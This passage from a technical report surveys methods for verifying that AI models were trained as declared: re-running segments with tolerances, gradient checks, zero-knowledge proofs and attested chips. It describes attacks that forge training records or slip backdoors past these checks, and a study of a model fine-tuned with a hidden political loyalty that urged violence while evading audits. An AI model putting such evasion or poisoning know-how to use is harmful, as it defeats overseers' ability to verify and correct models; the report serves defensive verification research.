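A tolerance is useful only if honest re-runs end up much closer to the record than unrelated models do. Jia and colleagues therefore trained pairs of models independently, with different initial weights and batches, and used the distance between them as an upper limit for the tolerance. The table gives their results for ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, as a share of that distance. Every re-run used the original initial weights, data order and settings.

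| Length of the re-run | Largest honest difference |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.001 |
| The whole run (78,000 steps) | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 0.569 |

After a full run, an honest re-run was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model, so no tolerance could have accepted the re-run and rejected the unrelated model. When the verifier restarted from a saved checkpoint after every pass through the data (390 steps), the difference stayed well below 1. A verifier who relies on a tolerance therefore needs short segments, and the trainer must store more checkpoints.

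Jia and colleagues also prove that if every step adds fresh, independent noise, the uncertainty about the final weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. They conclude that nobody can reproduce an entire training run exactly. This conclusion no longer holds, because later deterministic kernels such as FoldAttention remove the noise assumed in the proof. PyTorch's deterministic operations were much less complete in 2021. At best, they halved the difference for ResNet-20, but they gave no improvement for the larger ResNet-50 and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

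The problem remains when the hardware differs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that the weights on different types of GPU drifted further apart as training continued.

### Records that passed for less work

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged records that passed verification under a range of settings, with a fraction of the work of honest training. Several of them had also worked on the original scheme. Their result contradicted the claim that forgery takes as much work as training. An earlier group had reported a similar result, but it held only for lenient settings that the verifier could easily tighten.

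Whatever the tolerance, a great many sets of weights lie within it, because a distance reduces millions or billions of differences to one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) concludes that a small distance shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, not that the training step produced exactly those weights.

Tightening the tolerance helps only until honest runs start to fail. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can find the best tolerance without a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, and no such model exists. They suggest that comparing the direction of each update as well as its size might help. They conclude more broadly that nobody can prove such a check robust until researchers understand optimisation in deep learning much better. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still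 listed robustness to adversaries as an open problem for Proof-of-Learning.

Even with a limit on each segment, differences can also add up over the whole run. If a run has 1,000 segments and each may end 0.01 away from the honest result, the total difference could reach 10. Honest rounding errors partly cancel out because they point in all directions, but deliberate errors can be chosen to point the same way.

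### Checking which data the trainer used

Choi and colleagues aimed to establish what data produced a model, a harder goal than Proof-of-Learning's. The trainer discloses the data, code and checkpoints. The verifier applies tests that need little compute to every segment of training and re-runs only the suspicious segments.

The main test relies on a short-lived form of memorisation. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on a training example. If those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, the example's memorisation is 0.2. They found that average memorisation of a segment's data peaks at the first checkpoint after the segment and then fades. A verifier can sample 1% of the data from each segment and check whether memorisation peaks at the checkpoint expected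 from the training record.

A related test estimates how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much each example's memorisation rose during the segment and finds the level that 10% of the held-out examples fall below. If the trainer skipped the whole segment, about 10% of the segment's examples should fall below that level too. If only 1% do, the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of the data.

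The trainer must also derive its random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of the data gives a completely different order. A trainer that already has a set of weights would therefore find it very hard to choose data to fit them. Choi and colleagues say that their methods together defeat every attack on Proof-of-Learning published up to that time.

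The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The tests detected records that joined two separate runs and records with invented checkpoints, and they could distinguish honest segments from those missing as little as 5% of their data. Memorisation also appeared in the public Pythia models, more clearly at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. The new tests took about 1.3% of the computation of the training run, which makes it practical to apply them to every segment.

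Undeclared data is much harder to detect, since the verifier has no copy to test for memorisation. Extra data makes the weights move further, and in the experiments this stood out when the trainer added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more from a different source. But 5% of a segment here is about 25 million tokens, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions, backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. Memorisation also seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, so the test may be least reliable when a planted change is most likely to survive.

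### Comparing gradients

*OVIG*, published in June 2026, also uses a tolerance but compares gradients instead of weights. The provider that fine-tunes the model saves and commits to the training state every *s* steps, and a committee re-runs a random sample of the segments between saved states.

After re-running a segment, each committee member has its own resulting weights and the weights the provider committed. It computes the gradient at both sets of weights, using the same batch, and subtracts one gradient from the other, weight by weight. If the provider is honest, the two gradients should be almost the same.

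Comparing gradients might work better than comparing weights because it gives more importance to the changes that affect the loss most. For example, suppose the loss is 50*a*² + 0.5*b*² for two weights *a* and *b*, so the gradient is (100*a*, *b*). Changing either weight by 0.001 moves the weights the same distance, but it changes the gradient by 0.1 if the weight is *a* and by only 0.001 if it is *b*.

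*OVIG* also sorts the differences by size and checks 23 points in the sorted list, from the 1st percentile to the largest difference, each against its own limit. It does this for the absolute differences and again for the differences relative to the size of the gradient. It checks many points because a single number summarizing all the differences can hide a large change to a few weights.

The limits come from honest runs on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For each weight, the calibration takes the largest difference between the original run and any of these runs. It then computes the 23 percentiles of these differences and multiplies them by a safety factor of 3. Differences between honest runs are largest early in training, so limits from a short early run are usually loose enough for the rest. To save time, the committee can check a random sample of the weights. For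 a layer with 24.9 million weights, sampling 200,000 of them cut the time to calculate the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds and left the limits almost unchanged.

### False alarms

Before adding the safety factor, *OVIG* calibrated its limits on 100 steps and tested them on the next 3,000 honest ones. Across language, image classification and image generation models, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of those steps. With the safety factor, the same limits mostly worked for other input lengths, other sets of trained layers and other GPUs, with at most 0.1% of honest steps rejected. The worst case was a change of dataset, where limits calibrated on a collection of mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest steps on a general instruction dataset.

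These rates are low for one segment, but an audit checks many segments and fails the run if it rejects any of them. In a million-step run with *s* = 2,000, a 5% sample contains 25 segments. If 0.1% of honest segments exceed the limits, an honest provider fails about 2.5% of the time. At 1.1%, it fails about 24% of the time. The tests of reused limits covered only single steps, so the rates for long segments may differ. They would have to be very low to match the 0.5% failure rate per audit that *OVIG* assumes when it sets the provider's deposit. An owner could avoid the worst cases by recalibrating the limits for each dataset.

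### Attack tests

*OVIG* first tested four ways a provider might cheat: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing in lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. With *s* ranging from 1 to 4,000, the committee's check caught every altered segment and rejected no honest ones. At *s* = 1, the average differences ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit, so a provider would be unlikely to pass off this kind of cheating as rounding.

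In a harder test, the attacker knew the limits and pushed each update as far towards a chosen wrong answer as the limits allowed. The targets were 100 examples per model where the right answer was only just ahead of the runner-up, which should make them the easiest to change. With no check, the attack changed 86% of these answers for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and all of them for two smaller models. Within *OVIG*'s limits, it changed none. In a related experiment with no check, the attack hardly affected standard test scores, so the owner probably would not have noticed it from those scores.

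The same attack shows that a tolerance on weights becomes looser as segments get longer. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the only check was a limit on the straight-line distance between weights. With *OVIG*'s limits, the share was 0% in every case.

| Steps per segment | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
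| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

A check based on the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues did not reduce the attack's success rate for Qwen3-4B, which stayed at 86%. This is unsurprising because the provider did train on the declared data.

These results are good evidence that comparing gradients is better than comparing distances between weights. They are weaker evidence that the limits prevent backdoors, because the attacker changed individual answers during 100 training steps, while a real attacker could spread a change over the whole run. Within the limits, the attack raised the score of the wrong answer by about 0.000003 on average, compared with 0.6 without them. If the effect accumulated at that rate, it would reach about 0.03 after a million steps. This crude extrapolation suggests that the cumulative effect over a long run needs to be tested separately.

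### Storage, computation and scope

*OVIG* estimates the storage needed for a million steps of fine-tuning a layer of Qwen3-4B that has 24.9 million weights. Saving the trained weights after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Saving them every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 gibibytes, or 1,996 times less. Any method that keeps one state in 2,000 would save about as much storage, but *OVIG*'s limits still stopped the tested attacks with 2,000 steps between saves, whereas a limit on the distance between weights did not.

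Verification by a committee of five added 14.3% to the computation when *s* = 2,000 and the committee checked 5% of the segments. Checking 10% added 28.4%. With single-step segments, a 5% sample brought the total to more than 16 times the original computation, because the committee had to load and authenticate so many saved states. These figures exclude calibration.

*OVIG* leaves several things out of scope:

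- **Attacks on the optimizer state.** The cost estimate uses plain gradient descent, which has no such state, but AdamW does.
- **Changes that don't show up in the gradients.** The committee computes gradients on declared data. A backdoor that stays dormant on ordinary text might have little effect on them.
- **Dishonest committees and calibration.** Most committee members must be honest, and so must whoever sets the limits.
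- **Providers who don't care about money.** The sampling relies on a deposit that the provider loses if it fails.
- **Privacy.** The committee sees the data and the weights.

The limits may also stop working after a large change to the model, the training method or the hardware. The tests on honest runs went up to about 1 billion trained weights, so they don't show how the method would perform on full training of a much larger model.

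### Deriving limits from the arithmetic

A verifier can also work out mathematically how large a rounding error can be. *DTX* (2026), the design of a chip for training AI models, argues that a limit derived this way is a rigorous check whenever two machines add numbers in different orders. The largest possible error in a sum of *K* numbers depends on the order:

- adding them one after another: (*K* − 1) · *u* · Σ|*x*ᵢ|
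- adding them in pairs, then pairs of pairs: ⌈log₂ *K*⌉ · *u* · Σ|*x*ᵢ|

Here *u* is the largest relative error of a single rounding, and Σ|*x*ᵢ| is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 4,096 numbers, the factor in front of *u* is 4,095 in the sequential case and 12 in the paired case. An honestly computed result can never exceed the limit, so the check raises no false alarms.

The disadvantage of proven limits is that real errors are usually far smaller than the worst case. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) found that measured limits for individual operations in finished models were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than proven ones. When they attacked Qwen3-8B under only the proven limits, up to 2.4% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded under the measured limits, even after they loosened those limits threefold.

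Proven error limits would be harder to use for training. Yao and colleagues apply them only to one operation at a time, because worst-case errors become far too large when they accumulate through a deep network, and a training segment contains many more operations than a single pass through the model. The proofs also assume that the hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard, but the matrix units that do most of the computation in large training runs don't follow it.

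### Exact matching or a tolerance

Exact matching detects any undeclared change in a checked segment, including changes to the optimizer values. The verifier needs no calibration, and honest segments always pass if the run is repeatable. But the trainer has to keep its software and machine layout fixed, and the verifier needs matching hardware or a substitute, such as recorded rounding or the CPU emulation by Badash and colleagues.

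Allowing a tolerance suits the way most developers train models, and it can be used for runs on mixed hardware. *DiFR* (2025), which covers checking the outputs of finished models, predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary where verifiers must accept several hardware and software setups. *OVIG* argues that exact re-runs are difficult to deploy in optimised training environments.

This argument has weakened since DeepSeek used deterministic kernels for a very large model and Achanta's small tests suggested that deterministic attention can add almost no time. *OVIG* reports that its method needs about 1,149 times less storage than recording rounding. But a verifier with the same type of GPU as the trainer doesn't need a rounding log, because it can keep just as few checkpoints and compare hashes.

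Exact matching therefore seems the better choice against a capable attacker when the verifier can get the same hardware. A tolerance is still useful for checking whether a provider did the work it charged for, since skipping work tends to cause large differences. It can also help after an exact comparison fails. If the difference looks like ordinary rounding, the verifier can check the software settings before accusing anyone, but it should then repeat the segment on matching hardware rather than accept the mismatch.

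### What would show that a margin is safe

To show that a tolerance is too small to hide a backdoor, researchers would need to know the smallest change that can plant a working one, measured in the same way as the tolerance. Suppose differences between honest runs never exceed 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.03. The safety margin would be hundredfold if a backdoor required a change of at least 3, but too small to trust if a change of 0.04 were enough.

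Finding that smallest change takes a determined search by people trying to defeat the check. They should know the tolerance and be free to choose any weights within it in every segment of the run, and to alter the optimizer values as well. The tests should use full training with AdamW at a realistic model size and include the last part of post-training.

The testers should then loosen the tolerance until an attack succeeds, because an attack that fails at every setting may just be a bad attack. *OVIG* did something similar by showing that its attack worked without limits and failed within them, and Yao and colleagues did so by loosening their limits threefold. Neither tested a backdoor that responds to a trigger or followed an attack through a complete training run.

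Even a long series of failed attacks wouldn't rule out a better one. Ruling it out would take a mathematical limit on how much a model's behaviour can change, for any prompt, when its weights move within the tolerance. With billions of weights, such a limit would probably be too loose to exclude a backdoor. Until someone finds a tight enough limit, a verifier who relies on a tolerance is trusting that the testers were at least as skilled as the attacker.

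## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware instead of re-running

To re-run a segment, the verifier needs the trainer's weights and data, which a developer may refuse to give to a competitor or a foreign government. The verifier also catches a single false step only if it happens to re-run that step. A trainer could avoid both problems by supplying evidence for every step, either as a cryptographic proof or as a statement that the hardware signs. For now, proofs are far too slow for large models, and signed statements require trust in the chip's maker.

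### What a zero-knowledge proof would show

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a training step, the trainer publishes commitments to the batch and to the weights before and after the step, then proves that applying the training recipe to the starting weights with that batch produces the ending weights. A trainer who broke the recipe would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. If each step starts from the weights the previous one ended with, the proofs cover the whole run.

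Checking a cryptographic proof of training may take the verifier very little computation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer combines the proofs for every step of a LoRA run into a single 4.1-megabyte proof, which a laptop checks in 0.18 seconds.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. For example, suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check this with Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 2), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Here *Br* is (17, 23), and both *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are (63, 143). If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check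 takes about 50 million.

The verifier in this example sees all three matrices. In a real proof it sees only commitments to them, and the trainer answers random questions about the committed numbers. Most provers for large models use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of questions. For functions such as the exponential, the trainer shows that every input-output pair appears in a published table. *VeriLoRA* (2025) combines sumcheck and tables to prove that the forward pass, gradients and update of a LoRA step were computed correctly.

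### Why training is expensive to prove

These shortcuts save work for the verifier, but the trainer has to do far more than it did to train. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give four reasons:

- **Arithmetic.** Proofs use exact whole numbers, up to about 256 bits wide. GPUs are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.
- **Intermediate values.** The proof has to account for every number the step produces. For one LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, one layer after another.
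- **Commitments.** The trainer has to commit to all these numbers. Committing to a single list of 268 million numbers and proving it took 463 seconds on a server processor.
- **Memory.** The numbers may not fit on the GPU, so the program has to move or recompute them. *Sable* (2026), a prover for running finished models, builds each layer's values three times because the values for 16,384 tokens would fill several terabytes.

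LoRA avoids part of this work because the original weights never change. *VeriLoRA*'s trainer commits to them once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Full training changes nearly every weight at every step, so the trainer would have to commit to all of them again after each one.

### Proving times so far

Early proofs of training covered tiny models. One 2023 system proves the training of a model with about 1,000 parameters. When Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) re-ran it in *zkLLMPoT*, it took 600 seconds, after more than an hour of making commitments. *zkDL*, also from 2023, reached neural networks with millions of parameters. Kaizen and ZKAudit followed in 2024.

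| System | Model | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| ZKAudit (2024) | Image classifier, 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | LoRA, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* (2025) | LoRA, 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

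The systems differ in hardware, security level and rounding, so the times are only roughly comparable. But *VeriLoRA*'s proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps. At 249 seconds per step, a 1,000-step fine-tuning run that takes about four minutes would need almost three days of proving. When Xia and colleagues ran the program on a 13-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token text, one step took 327 seconds and needed more than 40 gigabytes of GPU memory.

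Checking *VeriLoRA*'s proofs took 14% to 31% as long as making them, which is still more than a hundred times as long as the training step. A verifier allowed to see the weights and data would do less work by re-running the step.

These systems also round the model's numbers to whole numbers before proving anything. The proof therefore covers a slightly different computation from the floating-point one that GPUs normally perform, and the two would produce different weights. A trainer could avoid this by training in whole numbers from the start. Proofs for running finished models give some indication of how useful that might be. Xia and colleagues list a company, Attestable, that reports proving a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100, using 8-bit whole numbers. As of June 2026, no frontier developer was known to pretrain entirely in whole numbers.

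*zkLLMPoT* proves a finished checkpoint's loss rather than the training that produced it. The trainer commits to the checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. By adding up timings for the separate operations, Liang and colleagues estimate a time of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, however long the training lasted. The proof is useful for checking claims about a model's abilities, but it doesn't show where the weights came from and would probably miss a backdoor.

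### A proposal for frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could work for the largest models. They cite an earlier estimate that proving such training would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Their design avoids most of this by proving only random samples:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the recipe, the starting weights and the dataset.
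2. At every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer and the trainer publishes the hashes. A device that the auditor has installed hashes the traffic between machines.
3. Once the record is fixed, the auditor picks a step, an operation within it and some random entries of the result.
4. The trainer repeats the operation from stored weights. It then proves that the chosen entries are correct and agree with both the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

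Without the device on the network, a trainer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The device also reveals undeclared steps, since every step produces traffic.

The proofs would cover the GPU's own BF16 and FP32 arithmetic. Freivalds' algorithm checks that *AB* = *C* by comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr* for a random vector *r*. It fails in this arithmetic because the two calculations add terms in different orders and round differently, so an honestly computed result would fail the check. The design instead recomputes each sampled entry, one multiplication and addition at a time. It splits every number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses about 90 equations to check each multiplication and addition.

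The auditor samples 4,605 entries from each matrix it picks. If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰. Smaller changes are much easier to miss. *BadEngram* altered 0.019% of a model's parameters. If an attacker changed the same share of a matrix's entries, the sample would miss them about 42% of the time, even if the auditor had picked the altered matrix.

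If a trainer altered a single operation, the auditor would probably not pick that operation to check. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 proofs of a single operation each, 500 of one layer, 100 of six layers and 10 of a complete step. These proofs are therefore far less likely to reveal one altered operation than re-running a random 1% of steps. The design is better at checking how much computation a trainer used. If the trainer secretly used twice the declared data, seven random checks of the batches would catch it with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

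### What they measured and what they estimated

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Deterministic training | Measured: 1.6% to 8.2% more time for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | 1.6% to 3.3% with a first version; 0.5% to 1.5% is a target |
| Proof of a full step at 405 billion parameters | Estimated: 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 |
| All proofs for a $100 million run | Estimated: $326,000 |
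| Proof of the backward pass in floating point | Never shown for a full language model |
| Matching network traffic to the model's values | Unsolved |
| Deployable proof of concept | Estimated: about 36 months |

The measured overhead of determinism rose with text length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. These figures apply only to data parallelism with the model's weights spread over the GPUs. For the large sums that tensor parallelism needs within a machine, the deterministic settings tested reduced bandwidth by 64% or 89%.

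Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the backward pass the riskiest of the thirteen open problems they list. They aim to give a first demonstration on a model with only a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

Their circuit for matrix multiplication also seems to have a problem, because it assumes that the GPU follows IEEE 754, and matrix units don't. Such a circuit would reject honest results until someone rebuilt it for the specific GPU, using hardware models like those of Badash and colleagues. The list of open problems includes finding a general way to build circuits for different GPUs.

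Hardware faults could also make honest proofs fail. Published error rates suggest that a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, and a single flipped bit can look the same as tampering.

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models. It leaves out reinforcement learning, one of the phases most worth checking, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding request for follow-up work, says the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are too expensive or too easy to attack. The paper's design is detailed and useful, but the claim in its title that this "is possible" is still a prediction.

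### Chips that sign what they ran

Attestation takes much less computation because the verifier trusts a chip instead of checking the arithmetic. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It encrypts its memory and signs a statement containing a hash of the software it loaded. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The verifier reviews the training program once, hashes it, and compares that hash with the one in the signed statement.

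A hash of the program shows only which software started. To certify training, the program also has to hash the training data and the resulting weights, and include both hashes in what the chip signs. *Training Witnesses* uses an obfuscated program for a similar job, so it needs no special chip.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the company Mithril Security built a working example called AICert, described in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024). AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. As the machine starts, the chip records hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and the main system files, so a modified system produces different hashes. AICert then issues a signed certificate that ties the fine-tuning code, the data and the final weights to these hashes.

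AICert is a proof of concept that certifies only fine-tuning, on public data and rented GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited it. Its certificate shows which data the trainer used, but someone still has to inspect that data. Aguirre and Millet list poisoned data as a problem the project has yet to address, so their claim that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors is inaccurate.

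### The cost of confidential computing

AICert's security chip doesn't protect the GPU's memory while training runs. Confidential computing protects it by encrypting data wherever it could leak, and has become much faster for training. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that confidential computing made training steps on four GPUs take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, because the GPUs had to encrypt and check many small messages as they combined their gradients. Grouping gradients into larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

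According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor but not its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight B200s with and without this protection:

| Model | Without | With | Extra time |
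|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

All the extra time went into encrypted communication between GPUs, and the arithmetic was no slower. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but each comparison used the same machine and changed only the protection.

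These results come from a single machine, and frontier training uses thousands. In confidential mode, data sent from a GPU to another machine has to pass through the main processor at each end instead of going directly to the network, over an encrypted link that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training across machines. They expect that a new standard for securely attaching devices will let GPUs send data directly to the network once hardware supports it.

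### Where attestation can fail

A signed statement about training can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret. Someone who extracted a key from a chip, or obtained one from the manufacturer, could sign statements about training that never happened. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop about verifying AI development, says that current systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. In the case that matters most to governments, the suspect controls the data centre and has months of unsupervised access to the machines. The report concludes that attestation from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state is probably insufficient on its own, and suggests adding enclosures that record tampering and sensors that measure power use or other physical signals from outside.

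Software is another weak point, because the signed hash usually describes the program as it was at startup, and an intruder who exploits a bug later may leave the hash unchanged. Rival states may also distrust the few companies that make these chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification hardware would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

### The three methods compared

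| | Re-running | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the verifier trusts | Its own hardware and software | The cryptography and the proof software | The chip maker, its keys and the site's physical security |
| Cost to the trainer | Deterministic kernels (1.6% to 8.2% in one test) and stored checkpoints | About 1,000 times the computation of a LoRA step | 11% to 24% more time on eight GPUs |
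| Cost to the verifier | The same computation as the segments it repeats | From under a second per run to over 100 times the step itself | Reviewing the code, then checking signatures |
| Confidentiality | The verifier needs the weights and data | The verifier sees neither | The verifier sees neither, and the machine's operator can't read them |
| Largest model shown | 8 billion parameters for full training, 14 billion for LoRA | 13 billion, LoRA only | About 43 billion, for speed only |

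Of the three, only attestation could be practical for every step of a large run today, if its overhead across machines turns out to be low. It also requires the most trust.

### Combining them

Attesting every step and re-running a few is probably the most practical combination. If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating the hardware unnoticed and the verifier re-runs a random 5% of segments, a single altered segment escapes detection with a probability of 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Attestation provides nearly all the protection in this case. If the attacker alters many segments, the re-runs would probably catch the fraud even if the hardware were completely broken.

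The re-runs have to match, and confidential mode makes this harder. Asad and Grunseid warn that it makes the GPU's timers unreliable, so an autotuner may choose different kernels than it would on an ordinary machine. Confidential mode also blocks a feature for sending data to several GPUs at once, and the fast deterministic sums in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' tests appear to depend on that feature. This makes the trainer's record of its kernels and order of addition even more important.

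Proofs could later replace re-runs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates recording evidence from evaluating it. Devices on the network record what the machines send, and verifiers then re-run random samples on isolated computers, or ask for zero-knowledge proofs if these become the better choice. A trainer who expects to prove parts of a run later should record both SHA-256 and Poseidon hashes, because SHA-256 takes about 100 times as many equations to prove as Poseidon, which was designed for use in proofs.

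## What a matching re-run proves, and who has to run it

Suppose a verifier loads the recorded state at the start of a segment, runs the declared steps, and gets a state whose hash equals the one the trainer committed to. The match proves one thing: under the declared recipe, the recorded start state leads to the recorded end state. If *S*ᵢ is the state at boundary *i* and *F*ᵢ stands for all the declared steps up to the next boundary, the verifier now knows that

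*S*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ)

A matching re-run doesn't prove that *S*ᵢ was correct or that the recipe produces a safe model. If the verifier also generates the initial weights and re-runs every segment, and all of them match, each match confirms the starting point of the next segment, so the final weights must be what the recipe produces from the initial ones. Re-running a random sample of segments supports the same conclusion with less certainty.

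In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this property faithfulness. They distinguish it from uniqueness, which means that nobody could feasibly have produced the record without running the declared training. A match establishes only faithfulness. A trainer might get its weights another way and then construct a record that leads to them, so verifiers also want random initial weights and a random data order.

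Good behaviour in tests of the finished model doesn't establish that the trainer followed the declared process, as *OVIG* points out. A re-run checks the process but not the behaviour, so a verifier needs both the re-run and the tests.

### Poisoned data in the declared recipe

A re-run trains on the same data as the original run, so it reproduces the effects of any poison in that data and still matches. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes behavior that could pass this check. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, for example through political violence. It did so in about 70% of the test conversations with such users, at all three sizes. In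 other conversations it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

Auditors who could only talk to the models did badly. They tried five scripted techniques, such as questioning the model directly or writing the start of its answer, and found nothing unless they already knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time.

Lamerton and Roger then diluted the poison with ordinary conversations and trained the 7-billion-parameter model again. They also had another AI model rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were, on a scale of 1 to 5.

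| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appeared | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

If a trainer had committed to any of these datasets and trained deterministically, every segment would have passed a re-run. The experiment doesn't show how little poison is enough, because each model was trained on about 48,000 poisoned examples and only the amount of clean text changed. A simpler backdoor needs far fewer. In the same setup, 896 were enough to make a fixed phrase trigger a fixed reply every time, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in pretraining.

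The last column suggests that inspecting the data is a better defence here than questioning the model. Re-running makes inspection more useful because a match ties the weights to a dataset the trainer can no longer change. If the model behaves suspiciously a year later, investigators can search the data it was actually trained on. Baker and colleagues suggest storing code and data securely until better methods of analysis exist, which might deter an attacker who knows today's methods are weak.

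Inspecting the data can fail too. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge couldn't filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears anywhere in the data, and the model develops both by generalising. A re-run would not expose an insider who got such data into the declared recipe.

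### Code and software that both sides share

The recipe's code can also be malicious. In the two-weight model, an honest step changes the weights from (1, 2) to (0.85, 1.95), but the declared code could contain a line that overwrites the weights with two numbers hidden in the batch. The verifier's machine would run the same line and get the same weights, so the segment would pass even though no real training took place.

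Baker and colleagues describe this attack and suggest requiring the code to have a fixed structure. One function computes the loss, another computes the gradient, and a third turns gradients into an update. The verifier's own program connects them and prevents them from doing anything else. The update function never receives the training data, so it can't copy weights out of it. The verifier can also replace the trainer's gradient function with its own. The replacement would probably do some additions in a different order, so the verifier would have to compare the gradients within a tolerance. An attacker would then have to hide the change inside the loss function, where the verifier can concentrate its inspection.

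Reading the source code won't reveal tampering in the software that turns it into a GPU program. An exact re-run normally copies the trainer's compiler, libraries and driver, so it copies their flaws too. For example, a library might contain a hidden change that triples the gradient whenever a certain phrase appears in the batch. If the trainer and the verifier both use that library, they get the same wrong weights.

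Software developers face the same problem with ordinary programs. As Hatta explains, publishing source code doesn't protect users from a compromised build server, the machine that compiles the program, unless someone can check independently that the program came from that source. Projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, therefore work on reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. A verifier could compile its own copy of the training software and compare its hash with that of the trainer's copy.

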